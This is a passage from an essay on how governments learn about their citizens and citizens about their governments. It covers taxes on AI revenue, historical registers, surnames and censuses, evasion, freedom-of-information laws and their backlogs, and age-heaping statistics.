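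Oil states still depend on their people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order or side with a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over much of this work too, so an AI-funded state might need its citizens even less than an oil-funded one.

No government yet lives mainly on taxes from AI, so the evidence is indirect. North and Weingast note that medieval kings mostly honored their debts, but that several seized their creditors' wealth when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. The Jews were a persecuted minority, so their fate is a poor guide to what would happen to a whole electorate, but it shows how little protection people have if a ruler's only reason to respect their rights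 is that he needs their money.

The comparison with oil also depends on who owns the source of the revenue. A government usually owns the oil under its territory, and nobody can move an oil field. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals already avoid tax by moving digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, the owners of such mobile assets would get excellent terms from governments. A government that depended on these owners would still have a fiscal contract, but with a few companies instead of its citizens. It might explain its plans to those companies in detail and tell everyone else very little.

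Besides taxing AI companies, governments are becoming their investors and customers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) lists a British commitment of £1 billion to AI infrastructure and US Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million with AI companies. A state that owned a large share of its AI industry would be more like an oil state, because it would receive that income without needing taxpayers to agree.

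Most countries have no leading AI company. They could lose income from taxes on wages and gain little in return, which would leave them short of money, whereas rentier states have plenty. A government in that position might offer its remaining taxpayers a better bargain, or it might raise money by force, as the Stuarts did during decades of shortage.

Voting rights could survive the loss of income tax. In modern democracies the vote does not depend on paying tax, and politicians court pensioners who receive more from the state than they pay in. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but expect them to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. They also expect governments to lose less by rolling back the liberties of people who contribute little, which would weaken elections further. Norway is only partly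 reassuring, since Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and staffing the state after oil revenue began.

Governments could use AI revenue to pay benefits to people who lose their wages. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have some over the state. Ana is already in this position, because the agency can stop the money that pays her rent and she has nothing to withhold in return.

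### Taxing AI to restore the bargain

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. AI companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes, and the tax would be a percentage of that charge. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, and the money would go to the customer's country, so that countries without AI companies would benefit too. Irwin and colleagues prefer this to a tax on computation, which would fall by half if a company halved the computation needed to write the same text, although the text would replace as much human work as before.

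To collect the tax, governments would have to learn to read AI companies, which can misreport how many tokens they process. The cloud companies that run the models would check the reported numbers against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet worked out how to make the cloud companies' check reliable or how to set the standard rates. A business that runs an openly available model on its own machines could escape the tax. Small countries might also struggle to impose it, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services.

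Even a token tax that worked perfectly might not give governments a reason to open their books. Suppose the citizens whose income has fallen to 40 also use AI services worth 60. Their ruler taxes these services at 30 percent and, through the cloud companies, collects 90 percent of what is due, or 16.2. Together with the 4.8 that citizens pay while his books are closed, he now collects 21, the same amount he used to collect with open books. Opening them would still bring in only 3.6 more. His citizens may be paying much of the new tax through higher prices, but they cannot withhold it unless they stop using AI.

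A legislature could make openness a condition of the token tax. It could authorize the tax for one year at a time, and renew it only after an independent auditor had published what the government did with the money and how its AI systems had treated the people they assessed. The government would then need to open its books no matter who paid the tax, much as William III needed Parliament's agreement to fund his war with France. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax early, before they lose their incentive to do so, and the same reasoning favors setting any conditions early. Legislators would also need a reason to enforce the conditions, as Parliament did in the 1690s because the taxes came from the people it represented.

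## Historical evidence on how states learned to read people and how people hid

A ruler who wanted to tax people without bargaining with them had to learn who they were and what they owned. Officials in Europe and Asia used much the same tools: fixed surnames, land registers, censuses and standard measures. Historians can study these tools closely because they produced so much paperwork, but the people who avoided them are harder to study.

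### Surnames

Most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century, as Scott recounts in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Neighbors told two Johns apart by adding a trade, a place or a father's name, which children usually didn't inherit. This worked well within a village, but a tax collector whose old list named John the smith might find only his son, John the miller, and have no way to connect the two.

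In 1427 the city-state of Florence tried to record the name, age, residence, land and wealth of everyone it ruled. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott treats these shares as a measure of the state's reach, but they may also reflect wealth, since great families such as the Strozzi used a family name to show who supported them. In the poorest and most remote parts of Tuscany, some people acquired family names only in the seventeenth century.

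In November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered all Filipinos to take a surname and issued a 141-page alphabetical catalog of names. According to *A sense of order*, a column in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, officials distributed the names by district, so most surnames beginning with R went to the town of Oas. Clavería wanted better census data and tax collection, but the names also helped officials find people who had moved without permission, presumably because a man with an R name stood out elsewhere. Clavería also sent an army against the highlanders of Nueva Vizcaya, according to *Franciscan Responses to Claveria’s Decree on Apellidos*.

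With fixed surnames, a clerk could match a person across a tax roll, a conscription list and a deed, but neighbors could no longer learn a family's trade or ancestry from its name. Officials matched records for different purposes. In the United States, they imposed English-style surnames on Native Americans while issuing the property deeds that helped settlers take most of the tribal land. In Canada, they gave surnames to the Inuit as part of welfare and health programs.

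### Land registers

Ming China (1368–1644) kept two sets of land records. In the Yellow Registers, village elders listed each household and its total holdings, and officials set taxes from these lists. Government surveyors compiled the fish-scale registers, named for the scale-like look of the plots drawn on the page. They recorded each plot's owner, dimensions, area and type of land, and drew the plot both on its own and on a map of the whole village. An owner who understated the size of his field would have left a gap on the village map between his plot and his neighbor's.

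Owners also had a reason to want accurate fish-scale registers. The government used them to issue certificates of ownership, which carried weight in land disputes. Because the tax bill came from the other set of records, an owner could register a field without directly raising his taxes.

The registers still became less accurate over time, and in 1581 the chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, ordered a new survey. He had the surveyors trained and paid in advance, made them sign their sheets and punished falsification severely. To get accurate information about its people, a state must also be able to check its surveyors' work. Zhang died before the government could combine the results nationally, although local officials used them.

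French officials had more trouble. In 1763 a royal minister failed to establish a register of individual plots because people saw it as a way to raise their taxes. From 1776 Bertier de Sauvigny, who administered the region around Paris, had surveyors measure only how much woodland, vineyard, meadow and plowland each parish had. He used the totals to share out the tax among parishes, which then divided it among their households. Objections arose in only about 2 percent of cases. People seem to have minded much less when the state measured whole parishes rather than their own plots.

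Napoleon's government also began by surveying whole blocks of crops, but in 1807 it ordered a survey of every plot, which took until about 1850. Surveyors drew a numbered map, and local landowners sorted the fields into classes by quality. Clerks then made one list by plot number and another by owner, so that an official could look up all the land a person owned in the district. The lists had no column for a neighbor's customary right to graze animals after the harvest or gather firewood. Clerks updated the owners' names, but officials left most of the maps unrevised until the twentieth century.

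Officials sometimes taxed an outward sign of wealth because it was easier to see than the wealth itself. A French tax from the 1790s let an assessor estimate the size of a house by walking around it and counting doors and windows. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. Scott blames the tax for more than a century of poor health in the countryside, though he gives no figures.

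### Censuses and measures

In a census, enumerators ask every household the same questions at about the same time, and clerks add up the answers. Governments have used the totals to estimate how many soldiers a district could supply and, in the United States since 1790, to allot seats in Congress. Census categories can also change the society they are meant to describe. In 1901 the British officials who ran the census of India tried to rank castes by social standing. The ranking gave caste associations something new to compete over, and they petitioned for higher places.

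A census starts to go out of date the next day, but a register follows each named person for as long as people report their moves, births and deaths. Bellamy (2019), in *The Paradox of National Registration in a Liberal State*, finds that the basic problem with the national registers Britain kept in both world wars was that they were valuable only if they stayed accurate, which required everyone to keep complying. The 1915 register soon decayed because people gained little by reporting a change of address. In 1939 the government linked registration to food rationing, which gave people a strong reason to report their moves.

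Measures had to be uniform before anyone could compare one village's land or harvest with another's. In the Paris region alone, the word *arpent* stood for fifty different areas, from about 0.31 to 0.51 hectares. Bertier de Sauvigny's surveyors had to record every area in both the local unit and the king's. Scott thinks local elites maintained this confusion to protect themselves from the Crown. It could also hurt poorer people, because a lord could collect rent in a larger basket than the one he used to sell grain. Many French communities asked for one weight and one measure in the lists of grievances they sent to the king in 1789.

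France introduced the metric system in 1795, but many people kept using their old units, and the government did not make the new ones compulsory until 1840. Some information disappeared with the old units. For example, some farmers measured a field by the number of days it took to plow, which depended on its soil and slope as well as its area.

### What people gained from being on the list

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish in England and Wales to record baptisms, marriages and burials. Szreter's *The right of registration* quotes Cromwell's reasons, which included settling disputes over age, descent, inheritance and legitimacy. According to the historians' website History & Policy (2013), the scheme was probably also meant to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists, but the registers came to serve as legal evidence for everyone. They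 did not require a literate public, since at most a fifth of men and a tenth of women could read in 1540.

Laws of 1598 and 1601 then obliged each parish to support its poor out of a local property tax. From 1662, further laws set out which parish was responsible for whom. When two parishes disagreed over which had to support a sick laborer, a magistrate could sometimes settle the matter from the register alone. Ratepayers were more willing to fund relief because they could check who was entitled to it, and workers could move for work without giving up all security.

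Szreter credits this system with helping England to escape famine deaths by the second half of the seventeenth century, earlier than the rest of Europe. England's farming and trade were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much the registers contributed. *Registration of Identities in Early Modern English Parishes* compares England with its colonies in North America and the Caribbean to investigate this. Colonists set up registers mainly to secure their property, but it also mattered whether registration came with a right to poor relief. People had more reason to keep a register going when it gave them something, as with the Ming landowners and the British with their ration books.

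A registered person can also prove that a field is hers. The economist Hernando de Soto argues that poor people in countries such as Peru cannot borrow against their homes because they lack formal title. Szreter adds that a title is of little use to an owner who cannot prove who she is. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott's essay in Cato Unbound, argues that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them.

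The same register can help a later government kill people. Dutch towns kept a card on each resident that listed their religion, and during the German occupation officials used these records, along with a compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to find people for deportation. The Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a much larger share than in Belgium or France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the records explain. In 1943 the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry, but most of the cards survived. To guard against such dangers, Szreter proposes treating registration data as the private property of the person it describes, closed to companies and state agencies except for research on public health. That would prevent routine misuse, but an occupying army would be unlikely to respect it.

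### Leaving

People who did not want to be counted could move to places that officials found hard to reach. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) applies this idea to "Zomia," the highlands from Vietnam to northeastern India, where about 100 million people live. In the valley kingdoms, rice grew in permanent paddies, so officials could count the fields and collect the harvest at a known time. Scott argues that many hill peoples descend from people who fled these kingdoms' taxes, forced labor, conscription and wars.

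Scott interprets the hill farmers' way of life as a means of staying out of the state's reach. They moved their fields every few years and grew root crops such as cassava, which can stay in the ground until a family needs it, so a tax collector would have to dig it up himself. Their small, flexible groups had no chief through whom a ruler could govern them. Scott also suggests, more speculatively, that some groups may have given up writing. He says his argument does not hold after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills.

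Victor Lieberman (2010), in *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?*, doubts that people fled on the scale Scott's argument requires. He also thinks Scott overestimates how much the valley kingdoms' power depended on manpower. His most useful comparison is with the interior of Borneo, where people were similarly scattered and mobile although no strong lowland state pressed on them. Steep forest with poor soil might produce that way of life by itself.

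Some hill peoples also used written documents to deal with states. The Yao, who live in southern China and the countries to its south, kept copies of a charter, supposedly from a Chinese emperor, that exempted them from taxes and forced labor and let them move freely through the hills. Whether or not an emperor issued it, the charter would have been useful only to people willing to deal with officials. Scott's account probably explains some migrations and crop choices, but it is less convincing as a history of the whole region.

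### Staying and lying

Most people could not leave. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott lived for about two years in a Malaysian rice village of some seventy households, which he called Sedaka. He describes poor villagers resisting without open defiance, by working slowly, pretending not to understand, pilfering and making false declarations.

The clearest example is the *zakat*, an Islamic tithe. Farmers had once given much of it to poor neighbors and religious teachers in the village. After the state government took over collection, the grain went to the provincial capital, and little of it came back to the village. Farmers were supposed to register the area they planted and hand over a share of the crop. They registered less land than they farmed, delivered less rice than they owed even on that, and often handed over damp or spoiled grain. The government received only a small fraction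 of what was due. The farmers never protested or petitioned, and officials never had to admit that the rule had failed.

Scott argues that small evasions can defeat a policy if enough people take part. He cites an estimate that nearly 250,000 white men deserted or avoided conscription in the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and he thinks this contributed to the Confederacy's collapse. He also attributes much of the Florentine census's failure to foot-dragging. Both governments failed to get what they wanted, but the people who hid had no say in what policy came next.

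### Mapping their own claims

People can also answer an official map with one of their own, which geographers call counter-mapping. Nancy Peluso coined the term in *Whose Woods Are These?* (1995), a study of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Government maps showed state forest where Dayak villagers had long farmed and gathered. Indonesian activists, often with foreign experts, worked with villagers to map village territories in the format officials used. Communities used such maps to oppose logging concessions and oil palm plantations, sometimes successfully.

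The largest claim of this kind came from the Canadian Arctic. In the 1970s the main Inuit organization had hunters, trappers, fishermen and berry-pickers mark on maps the places they had used during their lives. Earlier maps had relied on outsiders' observations. The Inuit used the new maps in negotiations that led to the creation of Nunavut, a territory of about two million square kilometers. The maps would probably have achieved much less without a 1973 Canadian Supreme Court ruling, which recognized that Indigenous land title could exist and so gave the government a reason to negotiate.

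Villagers who draw their own map have to make many of the same simplifications as a government surveyor. Two villages that shared a hunting ground must draw a boundary between them, and the people who draw it may ignore women or poorer families who also use the land. A logging company can also use the map to find valuable timber. Villagers who map their land give up the protection of being unknown in the hope of gaining rights they can enforce.

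### What hiding achieved

Hiding could save a person from the army or a family from hunger, but it often left others worse off. Suppose a French parish owed 1,000 livres in tax and had 100 equally wealthy households, each paying 10. If 20 of them hid everything they owned, the other 80 would each pay 12.50. The king would receive the same amount and might never notice. With the zakat, the government bore the loss, because the village owed no fixed total.

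Rulers also adapted. When French peasants built houses with fewer windows, the treasury could raise the tax per window. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in Cato Unbound (2010), thinks that planners who reshape society, as the foresters Scott describes reshaped their woods, often learn much of what they need to know.

Open refusal sometimes achieved more than hiding. In 1950, five years after the war that had justified identity cards, a British driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticized the police for routinely demanding cards. The government abolished the cards in 1952, partly to save money. Willcock risked little by refusing openly, since he had a public trial and faced at most a small penalty. A peasant who defied a landlord or a colonial army risked much more.

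People lose more by hiding from a state that provides more. A hill farmer who avoided a seventeenth-century kingdom escaped taxes and forced labor and gave up little, whereas an unregistered laborer in England at that time might have lost his claim to poor relief. Ana, the cleaner whose benefits a model stopped, cannot hide from the agency, because it pays only people who fill in its form.

### What the archives leave out

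Officials wrote most of the records this history depends on, and they wrote them for their own purposes. People who hid successfully are usually missing from the archive, so historians know most about those who got caught. Official complaints about evasion don't reliably show how common it was, because a tax collector who had stolen some of the money or set an impossible quota could blame the peasants for the shortfall.

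Even the evidence that people received Bertier de Sauvigny's survey calmly needs some caution. He paid his surveyors only after approving their work, so they had little reason to report trouble. The areas they measured are within about 10 percent of those in Napoleon's first land register, but this is only partly independent evidence of their accuracy, because some of Napoleon's surveyors copied figures from the old plans.

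Historians can check official records against sources that officials did not control, such as private letters, oral traditions and the remains of houses and fields. Many written sources on Zomia come from valley courts, which tended to describe hill peoples as barbarians who had never been civilized. That description does not distinguish people who had fled the valleys from people who had never lived there. Scott learned about the cheating in Sedaka because he lived among the farmers and they talked to him. From government records alone, he would have learned only that the village had a small, poor harvest.

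## Historical evidence on how governments became readable to citizens

While officials recorded their subjects' names and fields in registers, hardly anyone outside government could find out what the officials were doing. Kings treated their accounts as private, and parliaments often kept their debates secret. People gained access to both over many centuries, usually because a group that already had some power wanted to check on another group.

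### Laws that people could look up

According to Roman tradition, the judges of early Rome came from a few patrician families and applied rules that nobody had written down. The plebeians, the citizens outside those families, demanded a written code so that judges could not make up the law as they went. After about ten years of pressure, a commission displayed the code in the Forum on twelve tablets around 450 BC. Some of this may be legend, since the historian Livy wrote his account more than four centuries later.

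To bring a case, a Roman citizen had to know the exact spoken formulas and the days on which the courts sat, as well as the law in the Twelve Tables. The priests kept the formulas and the court days to themselves. The jurist Gaius describes a man who sued over his cut vines and lost because he said "vines" where the Tables said "trees." In 304 BC a clerk named Gnaeus Flavius published the formulas and the calendar.

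The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), argues that secret rules are not law, because people cannot follow a rule they cannot know. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials follow it. The European Court of Justice took a similar view after airport staff in Vienna ordered a passenger off a plane in 2005 because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The European Union had not published its list of forbidden items, and in 2009 the court ruled that the list could not bind passengers.

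### Debates and official files

The English House of Commons originally kept its debates secret because the king might punish members for what they said. By the eighteenth century the king was less of a threat, and secrecy mainly protected members from their voters. The House banned newspapers from reporting its debates, so one magazine printed them as debates in the fictional country of Lilliput. In 1771 the House tried to arrest several printers, but the magistrates of the City of London, who were quarreling with the government, freed them and arrested a messenger the House had sent. The House locked the Lord Mayor in the Tower of London for about six weeks, but crowds took his side, and the House never seriously enforced the ban again. From 1836 it published its own lists of how each member had voted.

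Sweden also opened its administrative files. Its Freedom of the Press Act of December 1766 abolished most censorship and allowed anyone to obtain and print official documents. The king had little power at the time, and two parties, the Hats and the Caps, competed to control parliament. The Caps had just won after decades of Hat government, which they accused of wasting public money in secret. Anders Chydenius, a clergyman who did much to shape the act, also believed in free debate on principle. His own party, the Caps, expelled him from parliament that year for attacking its currency policy in print.

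Sweden's 1766 Freedom of the Press Act depended on the king being weak. Gustav III seized power in 1772 and soon narrowed the act, and Swedes regained their full right to see official documents only after army officers deposed his son in 1809.

### Public accounts

In 1781 Jacques Necker, France's finance minister, published accounts that anyone could read but that were misleading. He wanted lenders to keep financing the war in America. His report sold tens of thousands of copies and showed ordinary revenue exceeding ordinary spending by about 10 million livres, but it left out the war, for which he had borrowed hundreds of millions. Readers had no way to check the figures, which no independent auditor had verified. In 1787 a later minister, Charles-Alexandre de Calonne, claimed that the crown had been in deficit in 1781, and historians still argue over who was closer to the truth.

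By 1789 Louis XVI needed new taxes, and the bargaining over them turned into a revolution. Article 14 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man gave citizens the right to establish, in person or through representatives, whether a tax was necessary and how the government used it. Article 15 gave society the right to demand an account from every public official. Neither article set out a procedure for citizens to follow, and France had no general law on access to official documents until 1978. French judges still use the Declaration, and in 2020 the Constitutional Council relied on Article 15 to rule that universities must publish their criteria for selecting students and the extent to which they used algorithms to do so.

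In the nineteenth century, legislatures began to demand accounts they could check. A British act of 1866 required each department to report its spending against what Parliament had granted. An auditor whom the government could not dismiss examined the reports, and a committee of the Commons questioned the officials responsible. In the United States, agencies sent Congress separate requests for money until 1921, so nobody could read the government's plans in one place. After the First World War left the country heavily in debt, Congress required the president to submit a single budget. Few citizens read budgets, but newspapers and opposition politicians could now read them on citizens' behalf.

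### What literacy made possible

Printed laws and accounts were of limited use to people who could not read. Someone else could read them a newspaper, but anyone who needed an official decision about her own life had to handle the paperwork herself or pay a go-between, who might cheat her. Zhang and Lee's *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France* examines how much this mattered through an unusual kind of marriage.

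A French widower needed the state's permission to marry his late wife's sister, as did a widow to marry her late husband's brother. The government granted more than 99 percent of these requests, so the main obstacle was the paperwork. One prosecutor's list of required documents had thirteen items, including birth and marriage certificates for the couple, their parents and their grandparents, an extract from the land register, and a notarized correction of any spelling mistakes in the other documents.

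Zhang and Lee compared France's administrative departments at thirteen points between 1836 and 1896, measuring literacy by the share of 20-year-old conscripts who could read. Where literacy rose faster, in-law marriages also rose faster as a share of all remarriages. A one standard deviation increase in literacy went with a rise of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in that share, depending on the period and the other factors in the model. The link held when Zhang and Lee controlled for draft dodging, their measure of disloyalty to the state. It also held when they controlled for marriages between cousins, which were common in the same sort of places and needed no permission. This suggests that the link does not simply reflect isolated farming families having more reason to marry within the household in some places. Past literacy also predicted later in-law marriages, but not the reverse.

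The data do not show whether the couples who applied were the ones who could read. Zhang and Lee also interpret the result as evidence of growing state power, since people who could handle forms brought more of their private lives under official rules. The same skill would have helped a villager read a tax notice or a report of a debate, but Zhang and Lee did not test that.

### Experts and procedure

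By 1896 at least 80 percent of conscripts in every French department could read. Governments were meanwhile taking on work that a literate person could not easily judge. Caputo traces this problem through American administrative law and calls it the "capability-accountability trap." A government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters then struggle to tell whether the experts are doing a good job.

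His history begins with the railroads. In 1871 a speeding train hit a stationary one at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people, but investigators found that the company had broken no law. States set up commissions of specialists who could examine the railroads' books, and Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission. It made railroads keep uniform accounts, which gave the government its first national picture of the industry. Shippers had a harder time reading the commission. If it misunderstood the market and set a bad rate, judges could not evaluate its economics and voters could not remove its members. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled for checking whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence on record.

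In the 1930s the New Deal extended this kind of government to the whole population. The Social Security Administration registered 26 million workers in four months with punch cards, and another agency set crop quotas from statistics that no single farmer could check. Businesses and their lawyers wanted protection from the new agencies. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a strict bill in 1940, but in 1946 Congress passed a compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act. The act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final decision, which people can then challenge in court.

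From the 1960s, laws on pollution and safety required agencies to answer questions such as how much lead in the air is dangerous. The courts demanded fuller explanations but rarely judged the answers themselves. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court accepted regulators' assumption that a permanent store for nuclear waste would do no significant harm to the environment, although nobody had yet built one. In *Chevron*, a 1984 air-pollution case, the Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

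Agencies responded by writing for the judges who might review them. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a 200-page preamble when it lowered the limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. According to Caputo, agencies that receive a large number of comments, as this one did, concentrate on those that seem likely to lead to a lawsuit, which usually come from companies that can afford experts. The procedure lets anyone read an agency's reasons, but a parent whose child has asthma is unlikely to get through them.

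Caputo does not measure how well outsiders could understand government in any period, and his own account suggests that they never had this ability rather than that they lost it. Judges and legislatures handed railroad rates to experts because they could not work out what a reasonable rate was. He documents most convincingly that courts shifted from reviewing an agency's decision to reviewing the steps it took to reach it.

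### A right to ask for the file

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let agencies withhold papers "in the public interest," and only people with a direct concern in a matter could ask for them. John Moss, a congressman from California, campaigned against this for eleven years with the support of newspaper editors. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act despite the agencies' opposition, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it in 1966. The act let anyone request a federal record without giving a reason, and sue if the agency refused. It has nine exemptions, for matters such as national security and personal privacy.

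Agencies delayed replies to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, charged high fees and classified what they did not want to release. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not inspect classified papers to decide whether they needed to be secret. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed changes that set deadlines for replies and let judges inspect such papers. President Gerald Ford vetoed the changes in 1974, and Congress overrode him. The act still applies only to existing records, however, so an agency does not have to write an explanation that it did not write at the time.

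### The Supreme Court's answer

Since 2024 the Supreme Court has moved power away from agencies. *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. *Jarkesy* (2024) gave people the right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses them of fraud and seeks a civil penalty. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will and ended the protection that independent agencies had since 1935. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

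Caputo thinks the justices are trying to simplify government so that outsiders can understand it. In *Slaughter* the majority argued that when the president is in charge, voters know whom to blame. Caputo's best evidence is that the same Court sided with agencies in 2025 when this made government simpler, as in *Seven County*, which limited how much environmental analysis judges can demand. A rival explanation is that the justices favor business, since *Seven County* cleared the way for an oil railway. That explains *Consumers' Research* (2025) less well, because the Court upheld a fund that charges telephone companies to subsidize service for others. Caputo grants that partisanship may also play a part.

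He agrees with the Court about the problem but not the solution. Technical questions do not become easier when judges decide them instead of engineers. Knowing that the president is responsible for an air-quality limit does not help a voter judge whether 9 micrograms is the right number, and she has only one vote for that and everything else the president does. The government is also losing experts as it adopts AI. Its agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, and an outsider may find these no easier to understand than the experts' work.

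### The spread after 1990

Only one of the countries that founded UNESCO in 1945 had a freedom of information law, according to the United Nations (2025). About a dozen countries had one in the early 1990s. UNESCO later counted 125 (IISD, *UNESCO Finds 125 Countries Provide for Access to Information*, 2019), and by 2025, 139 countries with 90 percent of the world's population had such laws.

Different people pushed for freedom of information laws in different places. In Eastern Europe, the laws followed the fall of governments that had kept secret files on their citizens. Journalists and academics campaigned for Mexico's law of 2002. China's rules, in force since 2008, helped the central government catch local officials who hid information from both it and the public.

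India's Right to Information Act of 2005 owes much to poor laborers in Rajasthan. Starting in 1994, a workers' organization there obtained the wage rolls and bills for village building projects and read them aloud at public meetings. Villagers who could not read recognized the names of people who had died or moved away, and heard about payments for work that nobody had done. The UN article describes a similar case in Maharashtra, where villagers used the act to trace missing money for a water project and got their taps. The article includes only successes, and UNESCO promotes such laws.

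To see how the laws work in practice, researchers sent the same two requests to public bodies in as many of these countries as they could. According to the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Launch of Report on Global Right to Information Stress Test* (2025), 51 percent of the attempts produced some information and 38 percent got no reply. Officials almost never refused with a reason. People can argue with a refusal, but if they get no reply, they don't know whether the record exists or the office lost their request. Two requests per country are too few to rank countries.

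### Backlogs

The United States publishes the most detailed figures. The table uses the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), which covers 117 federal agencies. The requests per employee are calculated from two of its figures.

| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 788,769 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Requests processed | 759,842 | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 |
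| Full-time staff | 4,262 | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Requests processed per employee | 178 | 266 | 339 |
| Overdue requests at year's end | 115,080 | 267,056 | 339,671 |

The backlog of Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests grew by 27 percent in 2025 while the number of staff fell by 14 percent. ProPublica journalist Shaw (2026) reports in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* that more than 600 information specialists have resigned or lost their jobs since President Trump returned to office. He also describes bounced emails and broken request portals. NOTUS reports that Trump also dismissed the head of the Justice Department office that advises other agencies on the act. The Energy Department tried to cancel requests in bulk, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA* (2026).

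Staff cuts explain only part of the problem, since the backlog had more than doubled between 2016 and 2024 while staff numbers rose. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the Education Department lost more than half its information staff and its backlog rose by 84 percent, but the Treasury lost 39 percent of its information staff and its backlog stayed the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* attributes delays to outdated internal systems and a flood of long and repetitive requests.

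The number of Freedom of Information Act requests is a poor measure of how closely the public watches the government, because the Department of Homeland Security receives 60 percent of them, many from immigrants who need their own files. The low rate of full release is also hard to interpret. Of the requests that agencies decided on their merits in 2025, they granted 19 percent in full and 75 percent in part, and refused 6 percent. But 61 percent of the exemptions they cited were for personal privacy, and an agency that blacks out someone else's address may still have released what the requester wanted.

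Homeland Security plans to use AI to find and black out sensitive passages in requested records. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that agencies already remove too much and that a system trained on their past decisions will do the same. Whether it does would depend on how the department trains and checks it, but the department has classed the system as not "high-impact," which exempts it from some of the government's rules on managing AI risks. Faster replies would still help an immigrant who needs her file before a hearing.

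### Reversals

Some countries have weakened their freedom of information laws without repealing them. Mexico's National Institute for Transparency was independent of the government and could order federal agencies to release files. A constitutional amendment abolished it in December 2024, on the grounds that it was expensive and duplicated other bodies' work. Mexicans can still request the same records, but under a law published in March 2025, appeals against federal agencies' refusals go to an office inside the anticorruption ministry, which answers to the president.

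Since 2019 India's central government has set the pay and terms of office of the information commissioners, who hear appeals when officials refuse requests. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 rewrote the privacy exemption in the Right to Information Act, with effect from November 2025. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it had no bearing on public activity or if its release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The exemption now covers all personal information. Officials may still release it if they think the public interest outweighs the harm, but an official who wants to withhold a wage roll like those in Rajasthan can now argue that it is exempt because it lists people's names.

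## Cross-country statistics on both kinds of legibility

Sweden surveyed its farmland from 1628 and opened its official documents in 1766. France mapped every field under Napoleon and his successors but had no general law on access to documents until 1978. Researchers need scores for many countries to find out whether states that know more about their people usually tell them more.

### Ages that end in 0 and 5

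People who do not know their exact age tend to give a census-taker a round number such as 40 or 45. Demographers call this age heaping. Births and deaths usually change only a little from year to year, so an accurate census finds nearly as many people aged 39 or 41 as 40. Where people guess, the counts spike at round numbers.

Whipple's index measures these spikes. Eight of the forty ages from 23 to 62 end in 0 or 5, so among 1,000 people in that range about 200 should report one of them. If 320 do, the index is (320 / 200) × 100 = 160. A score of 100 means no heaping, and 500 means everyone gave an age ending in 0 or 5.

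Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, argue that people learn their exact ages largely through the state. Governments set a minimum age for school or voting, issue birth certificates, and teach the arithmetic needed to work out an age from a date. In Central Asia in the 1920s, a woman's exact age became important only after Soviet officials required proof of it to register a marriage. Using data on more than 75 countries between 1950 and 2012, Lee and Zhang found that civil wars were less likely to begin where people reported their ages accurately, even after allowing for economic conditions.

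Lee and Zhang's *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017) uses the Myers index, which covers all ten final digits and corrects for most populations having more young people than old. The index is half the sum of the gaps between each digit's share and 10 percent, so it runs from 0 to 90. If 200 of the 320 people above gave an age ending in 0, 120 gave one ending in 5, and the other 680 people were spread evenly over the remaining digits, the score would be 12. This means at least 12 percent of people would have to change their final digit to make all ten equally common. Lee and Zhang found that states with more accurate ages collected more tax and provided more public goods. They think this is because a state that can see what individuals do can stop them from using public services without paying their share.

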